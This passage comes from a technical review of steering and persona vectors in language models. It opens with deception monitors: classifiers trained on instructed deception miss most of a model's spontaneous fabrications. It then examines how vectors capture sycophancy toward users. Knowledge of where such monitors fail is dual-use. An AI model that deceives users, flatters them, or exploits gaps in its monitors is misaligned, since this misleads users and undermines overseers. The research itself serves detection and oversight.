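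Averaged over the response, the instructed and spontaneous vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Two random directions would have a similarity close to 0, so the two settings clearly have something in common. But only about 27% and 19%, respectively, of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The rest may not be due to the instruction, because the two datasets also used different scenarios and labelling methods.

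These differences affected detection. Luikham trained classifiers to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart. Those trained on instructed responses recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though they correctly labelled nearly all honest responses. Those trained on spontaneous responses recognised 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. The best classifier trained on instructed responses did much better when it only had to judge whether a response was deceptive. It was 89% accurate on spontaneous responses, compared with 93% for a classifier trained on them.

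Acted deception therefore seems to be easier to recognise than real deception, and a monitor trained on it can perform very well until it is used on cases where the model wasn't told to deceive. The type of trait may matter a lot. A formal tone is probably much the same whether or not someone has asked for it, whereas deception usually involves a reason to deceive.

#### Judges that share the misconception

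A judge with the right idea of the trait can repair a bad set of examples. Let a share $s$ of the positive responses be misconceived, and suppose that these responses differ from the good ones by $\delta$ on average. Without a filter, the positive mean is off by $s\delta$. If the judge passes a fraction $p$ of the good responses and $q$ of the misconceived ones, the error becomes

$$\frac{s\,q}{(1-s)\,p + s\,q}\;\delta$$

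*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for a filter that picks out a model's likely training examples. The algebra is the same for a judge, as long as the filter doesn't shift the average within either kind of response. In the paper's example, $s$ = 0.5, $p$ = 0.8 and $q$ = 0.1, and the filter reduces the error to 22% of its original size. If $p$ = $q$, the filter changes nothing. If the judge prefers the misconceived responses, for example with $p$ = 0.6 and $q$ = 0.9, the error grows by a fifth.

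A judge may share the mistakes of the model it grades. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared several judge models' ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot replies with human ratings. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the people. When a classifier-like judge called Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

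Rao and Callison-Burch caution that people may have followed unstated conventions when using the scales, which would make all the judges look wrong in the same way. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a similar pattern in questions with known answers. Judges there marked a wrong answer as correct when they had reached the same wrong answer themselves.

None of these judges were filtering examples for steering vectors, but models that make the same mistakes about essays and factual questions probably make similar mistakes about sycophancy too. The persona-vector pipeline adds another reason for concern, since one model usually writes both the prompts and the judge's rubric.

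### Why successful steering doesn't settle the meaning

A vector can make the model defer even if it represents more than deference. In the invented example, (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, −1) all add one unit of deference. A judge that looks only for deference would score them about equally, although the first also makes the model gush and the last makes it colder. The score is evidence that $a$ is positive, but it doesn't measure $b$.

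Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the problem goes deeper than an incomplete rubric. A vector is non-identifiable if other vectors would produce the same observations, so that the observations can't single it out. For a small push, the change in the model's output is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the scores for possible next tokens respond to a change in the activation. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the output, then $J v_0 = 0$ and

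$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

The vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ would then steer identically, so no test of the model's output could distinguish them. Since $v_0$ can have any length, infinitely many vectors would have the same effect as $v$.

This kind of ambiguity is harmless for steering but can cause problems for monitoring. The extra part of the vector doesn't change the output, but it still affects the projection, so two vectors that steer identically can rank the same responses differently.

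The proof is correct under its assumptions, but it requires that some directions have no effect on the output. A model has many more possible tokens than numbers in an activation, so $J$ has far more rows than columns, and every direction could in principle affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of the space has no effect. But their estimate comes from how activations vary across 200 prompts, which can't reveal more than 200 directions of variation in a space of 2,048 or 4,096. A direction in which ordinary activations rarely vary might still have a large effect when someone pushes along it.

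The paper's own measurements suggest that this happens. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding to $v$ a perpendicular vector of the same length moved the next-token scores about as far as steering with $v$ had moved them in the first place. That shift was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the shift from replacing $v$ with a random vector. The paper presents this as reassuring, but geometry alone would give a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, because adding the perpendicular vector moves the activation by one length of $v$ and replacing $v$ with a random vector moves it by about $\sqrt{2}$ lengths. The ratios for Llama 3.1 8B were somewhat lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which is modest evidence that perpendicular directions matter less there.

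The more practical claim, that quite different vectors can produce the same measured behaviour, has better support. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular directions to vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, and trait classifiers barely registered a difference. They also compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and yet the classifier scores differed little. (Similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect, so this comparison is most informative where both clearly change the text.)

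Other experiments also found that vectors pointing in different directions can steer the same behaviour. Braun's vectors from seven types of prompt for the same behaviours pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for roles such as a sceptic changed sycophancy about as well as a dedicated sycophancy vector, though their cosine similarity with it was always below 0.17. Luikham's best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt. The instructed and spontaneous directions were almost perpendicular there, but both reduced deception.

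Vectors with different names can also have much the same effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five vectors for traits of an AI agent. All five mainly made the model more autonomous. The vector for persistence raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52. This vector would have seemed successful in an evaluation that measured only persistence.

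### Where does the model's idea of a trait come from?

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* suggests that most of a model's concept of sycophancy comes from much earlier in training than the stage where companies teach it how they want it to behave. The study follows four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from early in pretraining to the end.

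A model that has only been pretrained doesn't follow system prompts reliably. The researchers therefore gave the model short texts about a character called Alex, who in one text "operates with intent to cause harm", and had it continue a story about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the original prompts and questions in this form.

Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the model couldn't yet write the coherent examples needed to extract them. The evil vector was close to its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

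Vectors from these early versions still steered the finished chat model, although later training changed how easily each trait came out. Preference training in particular suppressed evil and sycophancy. Most of these results also held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat version.

The early vectors differed from the final ones, though. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. The examples also changed, with sadism becoming more common in the evil texts early in training. So the model starts with a crude representation of the trait and refines it, and both versions can steer its behavior.

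If a model's concept of evil forms this early, it probably reflects how people write about evil, including in fiction, news and online arguments. A company that later trains the model on a careful definition of sycophancy may change how often the model is sycophantic without changing what it writes when asked to be sycophantic. The study didn't test this directly, and it didn't trace any association back to particular training texts.

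Pretraining only partly determines the examples. The researchers also elicited evil through dialogue and narration, and each format brought out different aspects of it, but all of them produced vectors that worked. The model seems to have several related ideas of evil, and the prompt influences which of them end up in the average.

### The case for self-written pairs

Despite all this, there are two good reasons to use a model's own examples. The first is that they resemble the text the model will produce when someone steers or monitors it, which may explain why SIMS did better than steering with labelled data.

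It's less clear how much this resemblance helps. Bodin and colleagues tested a related idea, that a vector works best if its examples come from the data used to fine-tune the model. They made refusal vectors for Tülu 3 8B from seven datasets, three of which had been used to train it. As a control, they made vectors from the same datasets for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which isn't known to have been trained on any of them. They scored the vectors from 0 to 1 by how often each could change the model's response in the intended direction.

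| Source of the examples | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (in Tülu's training data) | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak (in Tülu's training data) | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot (in Tülu's training data) | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of training | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 0.730 | 0.667 |

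If matching the training data mattered, Tülu's own datasets should lose more of their effect in Llama than the others. They lost 0.03 to 0.06, while the others lost 0.04 to 0.14. The CoCoNot examples that Tülu was trained on also worked no better than those it wasn't. The quality of the dataset seems to matter more than whether it matches the model. But these were training examples rather than the model's own responses, so the test doesn't rule out an advantage for text the model wrote itself.

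The second reason is that what looks like a misconception may be what drives the model's behaviour. If deference and praise both come from one tendency to please the user, then $at + bm$ may describe that tendency better than $t$ does. A vector for pure deference would match the user's definition but might not correspond to anything in the model, and subtracting it could leave the tendency in place.

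Luikham's steering results fit this argument. In the spontaneous scenarios where the model had fabricated something, subtracting the instructed vector made 96.6% of the responses honest, compared with 86.2% for the spontaneous vector and 35% for random ones. (The first two percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29, so they differ by only three scenarios.) For omission, the spontaneous vector did slightly better. A vector made from acted examples of a trait can thus suppress the real trait, even though detectors trained on acted examples missed many real cases.

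But the argument only works if the model's behaviour in ordinary use comes from the same tendency as its examples. A model might accept a false claim because it lacks the information to correct it, or because its training rewarded short answers and corrections make answers longer. Its own examples of sycophancy wouldn't reflect these causes, so subtracting the resulting vector might make the model less flattering without making it more accurate.

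How reassuring this is depends on how the vector will be used. Self-written pairs are the right data for a researcher who wants to know what a model produces when asked for a trait, and the model's misconceptions are part of what the researcher wants to know. If a developer wants to reduce a behaviour and can check the result independently, what the vector represents may not matter much, as long as the behaviour decreases and nothing else gets worse.

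The argument is not very reassuring for monitoring, where the detector needs to match the user's meaning. A detector that follows the model's concept will miss cases where the two differ. Comparing models is also risky. If one model associates sycophancy with praise and another associates it with agreement, their scores on their own sycophancy vectors measure different things, so a lower score doesn't mean that a model is less sycophantic.

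## Does a sycophancy vector capture flattery, agreement or something else?

Researchers have done more to separate the possible parts of sycophancy than those of any other trait, so sycophancy is the best test of what a vector named after one trait might contain. In the invented example of a vector that mostly measured praise, deference and praise were perpendicular directions. In real models they are nearly perpendicular, at least in texts that researchers prepared to keep the two apart.

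### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) made separate vectors for three behaviours. Suppose a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks the model what it thinks.

- **Sycophantic agreement** is repeating the user's claim when it is false, here by answering 5.
- **Genuine agreement** is repeating the user's claim when it is true. If the user had said 6, answering 6 would count.
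- **Sycophantic praise** is an exaggerated compliment to the user, such as "You are brilliant", whatever the answer.

A model might also repeat a false claim because it can't answer the question correctly on its own. To rule this out, the researchers tested each question without the claim and kept it only if the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples and the correct answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one. Praise has no correct answer to check against, so the researchers introduced the user as a maths professor at Caltech, which made it plainly excessive to call them brilliant for a simple subtraction.

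The nine datasets covered arithmetic, translations and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The researchers varied praise independently of whether the claim was true, so neither predicted the other. They ran each model over these prepared texts and took the difference in mean activations for each behaviour at the end of the response.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 their similarity was about 0.07. Between layers 20 and 30, the vectors separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.97. The two directions became somewhat more similar again from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each agreement direction stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

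What a sycophancy vector captures depends on the layer. In an early layer, a vector for agreeing with false claims would also score agreement with true ones highly, and subtracting it could make the model contradict users who are right.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered with each vector. The first number below is the change in the behaviour they were steering, in percentage points, averaged over layers. The second is the change in whichever of the other two behaviours changed more.

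| | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Each vector mostly changed the behaviour it was meant to change. But the evidence on praise is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured praise by having the model complete the phrase "you are ..." and classifying the adjective it chose. Steering towards agreement might not change that adjective but still make ordinary replies more flattering.

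The effects were also much smaller on harder questions. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's false belief 49.8% of the time. Steering strongly with the sycophantic agreement vector lowered this to 45.3% in one direction and raised it to 52.7% in the other, while genuine agreement hardly changed. The vectors still worked separately, but they gave little control over sycophancy here.

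In the main experiments, the researchers chose both the texts and the correct answers. The results therefore show what a model's own "sycophancy" examples could mix together, but not whether they do.

### One kind of agreement or two?

Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that the model represents sycophantic and genuine agreement separately, rather than having a single overactive agreement feature. But in their datasets, sycophantic agreement is always false and genuine agreement is always true, so a simpler explanation also fits their results. The model might have one direction for agreeing with the user and another for saying something true.

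Suppose that agreeing adds $g$ to the activation and disagreeing subtracts it, while a true answer adds $r$ and a false one subtracts it. Sycophantic agreement is then $g - r$ and genuine agreement is $g + r$. The two kinds of disagreement are $-g + r$, when the model corrects the user, and $-g - r$, when it wrongly contradicts them. If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives vectors proportional to $g - r$ and $g + r$. When $g$ and $r$ are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these vectors is

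$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2}$$

In early layers, where the model may not yet have computed whether the answer is true, $r$ is small and the similarity is close to 1. The similarity falls to 0.07 when $r$ is 93% as long as $g$.

The same two directions can explain the selective steering. Adding $g - r$ makes the model more likely to agree and more likely to say something false. When the user is wrong, both effects favour repeating the user's claim. When the user is right, the effects oppose each other, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

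If this explanation is right, a model can agree sycophantically without having a special feature for sycophancy. That changes what we can infer about the model from the vectors, but it doesn't make them less useful. The explanation implies that the sycophantic agreement vector should point away from truthfulness, with a cosine similarity of about −0.7 in the middle layers. It also implies that a vector for agreeing with opinions should be close to $g$ alone, since opinions are neither true nor false. If $r$ is no longer than $g$, the cosine similarity between that vector and the one for agreeing with false claims should be at least 0.7.

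### Facts and opinions

The prediction about opinions holds in one model but fails badly in another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared factual sycophancy, where the model abandons a correct answer, with opinion sycophancy, where it drops a neutral position and endorses the user's view.

GPT-5-mini wrote the start of each conversation, in which a user makes a claim and an assistant corrects it or responds neutrally. The user then pushes back with a stock phrase such as "That's plain wrong", and the target model writes the next reply. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a person checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 88% of them. The target model wasn't told to be sycophantic, so these examples are closer to its ordinary behaviour than prepared texts or role-played replies are.

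The researchers made a vector and a classifier for each kind of sycophancy, then tested each one on both kinds. Classifier scores are AUROCs, and steering scores are the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual classifier, on facts / on opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
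| Opinion classifier, on opinions / on facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Steering on facts, with factual / opinion vector | 68 / 64 | 22 / 11 |
| Steering on opinions, with opinion / factual vector | 80 / 82 | 59 / 19 |

In Gemma, the vectors for sycophancy about facts and about opinions could replace each other. In Llama, a monitor built from factual examples would detect sycophancy about opinions only slightly better than chance. So even if two developers use the same method and check their vectors equally carefully, one vector may cover both kinds of sycophancy while the other covers only one.

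Vennemeyer and colleagues found their usual pattern in Llama 3.1 8B too. The explanation with one agreement direction and one truth direction is therefore incomplete, unless the vectors from Baez and colleagues contain something besides agreement.

Sycophancy vectors might capture wording rather than deference. A classifier given only the words of the replies reached AUROCs of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, nearly as good as the classifiers that used activations. For Llama it reached 0.88 and 0.84. The researchers had cut each reply down to the part that states the model's position, which often leaves a stock phrase such as "You are absolutely right". If Gemma uses the same phrases when it gives in on facts and on opinions, while Llama varies them, the vectors for the two kinds of sycophancy would be similar in Gemma and different in Llama for reasons that have little to do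 with deference. Training the word-based classifier on one kind and testing it on the other would help settle this.

Baez and colleagues show that separating the two kinds of sycophancy can help in practice. When they steered Llama with a single vector made from both, the lowest sycophancy rates without damaging the replies were 11% on facts and 14% on opinions. With two vectors at separate strengths, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. Part of the gain could be luck, since two adjustable strengths give more settings to choose from, but luck probably doesn't fully explain halving the rate on opinions.

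Which model is more sycophantic also depends on the kind of conversation. Excluding unclear replies, Gemma gave in more often than Llama on factual conversations (74% to 34%), but less often on opinions (26% to 44%). *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) objects to single sycophancy scores because two models with the same score may fail differently, one by seeking approval and the other by avoiding conflict. A fix for one may not work for the other.

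### Giving in and being wrong

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) directly compared sycophancy with truthfulness. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA, then expressed doubt about each answer. They counted a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one as sycophantic, which happened with 40.7% of Gemma's correct answers and 51.7% of Llama's.

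The researchers trained a classifier on each attention head and used its weights as a steering direction. In Gemma, they compared these sycophancy directions with truthful directions found for the same heads using Li and colleagues' method. The average cosine similarity was −0.22, and about a third of the 32 best heads for detecting sycophancy were also among the 32 best for detecting truthfulness. Steering towards truthfulness made the first and second answers more accurate, but the model still abandoned correct answers about as often as before.

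The similarity is negative, as the two-direction explanation predicts, but much weaker than −0.7. The method could account for part of the gap, because a trained classifier's weights are noisier than a difference in means, and noise pulls cosine similarities towards zero. The comparison also uses attention heads in a smaller model. Still, the result is some evidence that giving in to a user involves more than agreeing and saying something false.

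One example shows that steering can change some of these behaviours without changing others. Gemma first answers correctly that T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus. When the user expresses doubt, it apologises and changes its answer. After steering against sycophancy, it still apologises and tells the user that they are "absolutely correct to question me", but it keeps the right answer. Whether the steering worked depends on how sycophancy is defined, so a judge that checks the facts would count it as a success but one that looks for deferential language would not.

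In the same experiments, directions that detected sycophancy well didn't always work well for steering. A classifier on Gemma's residual stream separated sycophantic answers from others with 99.6% accuracy, but steering with the classifier's direction left the sycophancy rate at 41.2%. Steering the attention heads lowered the rate to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama.

### Steering towards a sceptic

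*Playing Devil's Advocate* reduced sycophancy using role vectors, even though these were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector. The role vectors came ready-made from the Assistant Axis research. The paper compared three of them (a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge) with a CAA vector made from about 2,000 labelled pairs. The test used philosophy questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers.

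On average, the three roles changed the log-odds of choosing the user's answer 68% as much as the CAA vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

Random vectors of the same strength had 39% to 56% of the CAA effect on average, with wide variation between vectors, which makes the figure for Qwen less impressive. The log-odds can also change a lot without changing many answers. The judge vector had 86% of the CAA vector's effect on Qwen's log-odds, but lowered the share of answers that sided with the user by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for CAA. One set of random vectors lowered that share by 5.3 points. The sceptic vector lowered it by 18.1 points, and in Gemma it slightly outperformed CAA.

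Steering a model towards a sceptic role might simply make it disagree more, including with users who are right. When an AI reviewer regraded the model's answers on 16 simple claims, eight of them true, the model got all 16 right whether it was steered with the sceptic, the judge or CAA, or not steered at all. The first version of the paper had reported that the critical roles kept the model accurate while CAA made it less accurate, but its keyword scorer had counted some correct answers as refusals because they contained "As an AI".

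So neither approach has shown an advantage in accuracy. The test also used very easy claims, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and the reviewer knew which vector had produced each answer. Harder claims, on which the model can be persuaded either way, would be more likely to show whether a sceptic vector makes it contrarian.

Steering towards agreeable roles, such as a peacekeeper or a collaborator, barely increased sycophancy in Gemma. This counts against defining sycophancy as the opposite of scepticism. If a model writes sceptical replies for the negative side of a contrast, the resulting vector may capture scepticism as much as sycophancy.

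The comparison doesn't include a persona vector for sycophancy, which would come from full replies. The CAA vector is a poor substitute because it comes from single-letter responses, which can't contain praise.

### What do people mean by sycophancy?

Whether any of this is a misconception depends on what people mean by "sycophancy". Dictionaries mostly define it as insincere praise of powerful people to gain something. AI researchers usually mean agreeing with the user instead of telling the truth, but they measure it in very different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, taking the user's side in personal conflicts, supporting their political views and failing to question how they frame a situation.

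*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between getting along with the user and being honest. It uses a rule with three conditions to decide whether a response is sycophantic, then classifies sycophantic responses by what the model aligns with, how the response shifts towards the user and how serious the consequences could be. Warmth alone presumably wouldn't count under this definition.

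Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed the ways of measuring sycophancy and found five main approaches, such as asking "Are you sure?" or having another model label the responses. None of the studies they reviewed explicitly measured whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues suggest that studies that don't measure this use a more modest term, like "agreeableness bias".

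Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, have since done this with 877 participants, who each read a conversation and rated the chatbot. Starting from 30 statements, the researchers arrived at a scale of eight, which fall into three groups:

- **Uncritical agreement**, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions.
- **Obsequiousness**, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please.
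- **Excitement**, such as enthusiasm about the conversation.

The ratings for these groups were related, but not closely enough for one to replace another. People also trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more. Sincerity is central to the dictionary definitions, but the scale leaves it out because statements about it gave inconsistent results.

Rehani and colleagues find evidence of a general sycophancy factor behind all three groups, but some of it may come from how they made the conversations. They instructed the highly sycophantic chatbots to both agree with and flatter the user, and the others to challenge the user. Combining agreement and flattery in the instructions makes them go together in the ratings. Agreement and obsequiousness had a correlation of 0.61 in one sample and 0.49 in another. If there were equal numbers of each kind of chatbot, the published averages and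 spreads imply a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 among chatbots with the same kind of instructions.

The system prompts used to extract persona vectors can create the same link. If the model is prompted to agree with people and make them feel good, its responses will combine agreement and flattery, even if it rarely combines them in its ordinary behaviour.

The scale also allows a rare comparison of people and models as judges. Three models rated all 838 conversations from which the human samples were drawn. The table shows how many points higher people and each model rated the highly sycophantic chatbots on a five-point scale. The figures for people come from the first sample to use these conversations.

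| | People | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Excitement | 0.42 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |

The models rated the chatbots as more different than people did on all three qualities, especially excitement. People rated the chatbots that challenged the user as almost as excited as the flattering ones, while the models rated them as far less excited. In another sample of people, who read different conversations, the difference in excitement was 0.40, so the choice of conversations probably doesn't explain the disagreement between people and models.

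Rehani and colleagues conclude that models can do what human raters do. This holds for telling the two kinds of chatbot apart, but the models seem to assume that a chatbot with one part of sycophancy has the others too. A judge that did this when filtering examples might accept an enthusiastic but honest reply as sycophantic. The study didn't test that case, because its chatbots differed in agreement and flattery at the same time.

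### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have compared a sycophancy vector from a model's own instructed responses with separate directions for agreement and praise in the same model. The closest is *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), which compares a CAA sycophancy vector with vectors for the six traits of HEXACO, a model of human personality. In small Llama and Qwen models, the sycophancy vector was most similar to the extraversion vector. Participants in Rehani and colleagues' study associated sycophancy more with agreeableness, so the vector may not match what people mean by sycophancy. But the vector comparison is preliminary, and the paper calls for more varied wording in the examples to keep the traits from mixing.

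The missing comparison would take little work. Someone could make the persona vector in the usual way, make agreement and praise vectors from Vennemeyer and colleagues' public datasets, and calculate the persona vector's cosine similarity with each at the same layer. If the agreement and praise vectors are perpendicular, the squares of the similarities give the share of the persona vector's squared length that lies along each. For example, similarities of 0.3 for agreement and 0.6 for praise would give shares of 9% and 36%. The other 55% would be something else, such as the effect of following an instruction to play a character.

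Vectors for the same behaviour differ between datasets, so we shouldn't expect a perfect match. In Llama 3.3 70B, Vennemeyer and colleagues' vectors from arithmetic and from general factual claims had a similarity of only 0.68. A persona vector with a similarity of 0.6 to the praise direction would therefore match it almost as well as we could expect from a vector made specifically for praise from another dataset.

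## What if the model cannot or will not write a true example?

The persona-vector method needs a target model that changes its behaviour on request. The model already shows some traits by default, so asking for them changes little. It refuses to show others, or writes something that passes the filter but isn't what people mean by the trait. The method has this difficulty with both evil and hallucination, which many researchers want to monitor.

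### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi sorted 53 traits by how Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b respond to steering. The traits cover how a clinician talks to patients, how a teacher talks to young children, how an AI agent goes about its tasks, and general traits such as sarcasm and the Big Five.

A trait's baseline is its average score without steering, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its gain is how far the score rises at the highest steering strength, averaged over the layers tested.

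- **Natural** traits have a baseline of at least 70 and a gain of at most 10.
- **Steerable** traits have a baseline below 70 and a gain of at least 10, and the score must tend to rise with strength in at least one layer.
- **Intractable** traits have a baseline below 70 and a gain of at most 10, or the method produces no usable examples of them.

| Steerable / natural / intractable | Qwen3-8B | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b | Average gain |
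|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17 traits) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 5 | 11.3 |
| Teacher (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

Evil is one of the five intractable general traits in gpt-oss-20b, but the paper leaves it out of its table. Hyperbole was the most steerable trait in both models. Hallucination was also among the most steerable in Qwen, as was sycophancy in gpt-oss.

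These labels are rough. Moving the baseline cutoff by 5 points changed no labels, but moving the gain cutoff by 5 points changed up to 10 per model. Optimism in gpt-oss has a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, which fits none of the three definitions, though the paper counts it as steerable. Averaging over layers can also hide a good vector. A trait that gains 45 points at one of five layers and nothing at the others has an average gain of 9, so it would count as intractable. Feng and colleagues' carelessness vector did work well at only one of five layers.

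The definitions don't require coherent text either. Evil counts as steerable in Qwen3-8B, but Jin and colleagues' evil vector scored at most 3.3 on the same model when they required readable answers. The two studies used different judges and probably different examples, so that requirement may not fully explain the difference.

The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so it graded its own answers in half of the study. Zeng and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on a third model's answers, and the trends for three traits looked similar. That supports using gpt-oss to judge other models but doesn't rule out a bias towards its own writing. They also ran no controls with random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model rather than from the trait. This could matter a lot, because random vectors had about half the effect of a real sycophancy vector in *Playing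 Devil's Advocate*.

### Traits the model already shows

Suppose a model's ordinary replies have 8 units of empathy. It reaches 9 when told to be empathetic and drops to 2 when told to be cold. The difference in means is 7, but 6 of those units come from the drop to cold replies, so the "empathy" vector mostly describes how the model stops acting cold.

The model might also follow the negative instruction just partly, so that empathy drops only to 7. The contrast is then 2, and any other difference between the two sets of responses affects the vector's direction more. If they also differ by one unit of formality, the vector is 8 degrees away from empathy in the first case and 27 degrees in the second.

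A small contrast can also make a trait look more fixed than it is. Zeng and colleagues add the raw difference in means, so a small contrast produces a shorter vector and weaker steering. A trait with a baseline score of 95 also can't gain more than 5 points. Subtracting the vector to see whether the trait disappears would be more informative, but the study didn't test negative strengths systematically.

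Whether a trait counts as natural also depends on the questions. The paper lists humour among the most natural traits in gpt-oss, but one of the humour questions, "Tell me a joke," asks for humour directly. (Adding the humour vector lowered the score by 27.4 points on average.) The agent questions describe a situation and ask the model how it would proceed. An answer that promises to put safety before efficiency scores well for ethics, even if the model would act differently with real tools and a real deadline.

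### What the psychologist's judgements show

Zeng and colleagues asked a board-certified psychologist, who hadn't seen the steering results, which of the 17 clinician traits are desirable. The psychologist chose seven, and these judgments matched the steering results on 16 of the 17 traits. Six of the seven, including empathy, epistemic humility and trustworthiness, were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits were. The exception was an exploratory stance, which wasn't natural in either model and which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation.

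The match is very unlikely to be luck. If the six natural traits had been drawn at random from the 17, the chance of all six being among the psychologist's seven would be about 1 in 1,800. But the match isn't very surprising, because the paper's justification for its list puts exactly these six traits under desirable norms. Companies train models to be helpful and considerate, and the result is some evidence that this training leads them to treat people in a way a professional would approve of. With only one psychologist, we don't know how much others would agree.

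These results don't show what the vectors mean, because the psychologist judged the traits and the baseline scores come from unsteered responses. If we replaced the empathy vector with a random one that had no effect, the baseline would stay the same, the gain would be close to zero, and empathy would still count as natural and match the psychologist's judgement. Zeng and colleagues can predict most of their labels without steering. A quick screen based on the baseline and on whether the model refuses gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss.

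To provide evidence about the vector, the psychologist would have had to read the responses used to make it and say whether the positive ones were really more empathetic than the negative ones, and how else they differed.

### Traits the model refuses or fails to show

gpt-oss-20b refused to write positive examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil". The positive set was empty, so there was no mean to subtract from. A related model did supply a vector that made gpt-oss give evil answers, so the refusals don't show that gpt-oss lacks a representation of evil.

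It is easy to notice when the model produces no usable responses, but if it refuses 95 times out of 100, the pipeline can still average the other five, which may well be unusual. They might all answer a question about a neighbour's lost wallet, and the "evil" vector would then largely represent petty theft. Readers can't tell this from the vector alone, which is a good reason to publish how many responses passed the filter and which questions they answered.

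Other models, like the earliest saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, don't refuse but can't write a true example. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that, once extraction became possible, vectors from versions with a low pass rate could steer as strongly as those from later versions. So a low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean a weak vector, but the vector may be based on a narrow version of the trait.

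### Malice or a stock villain?

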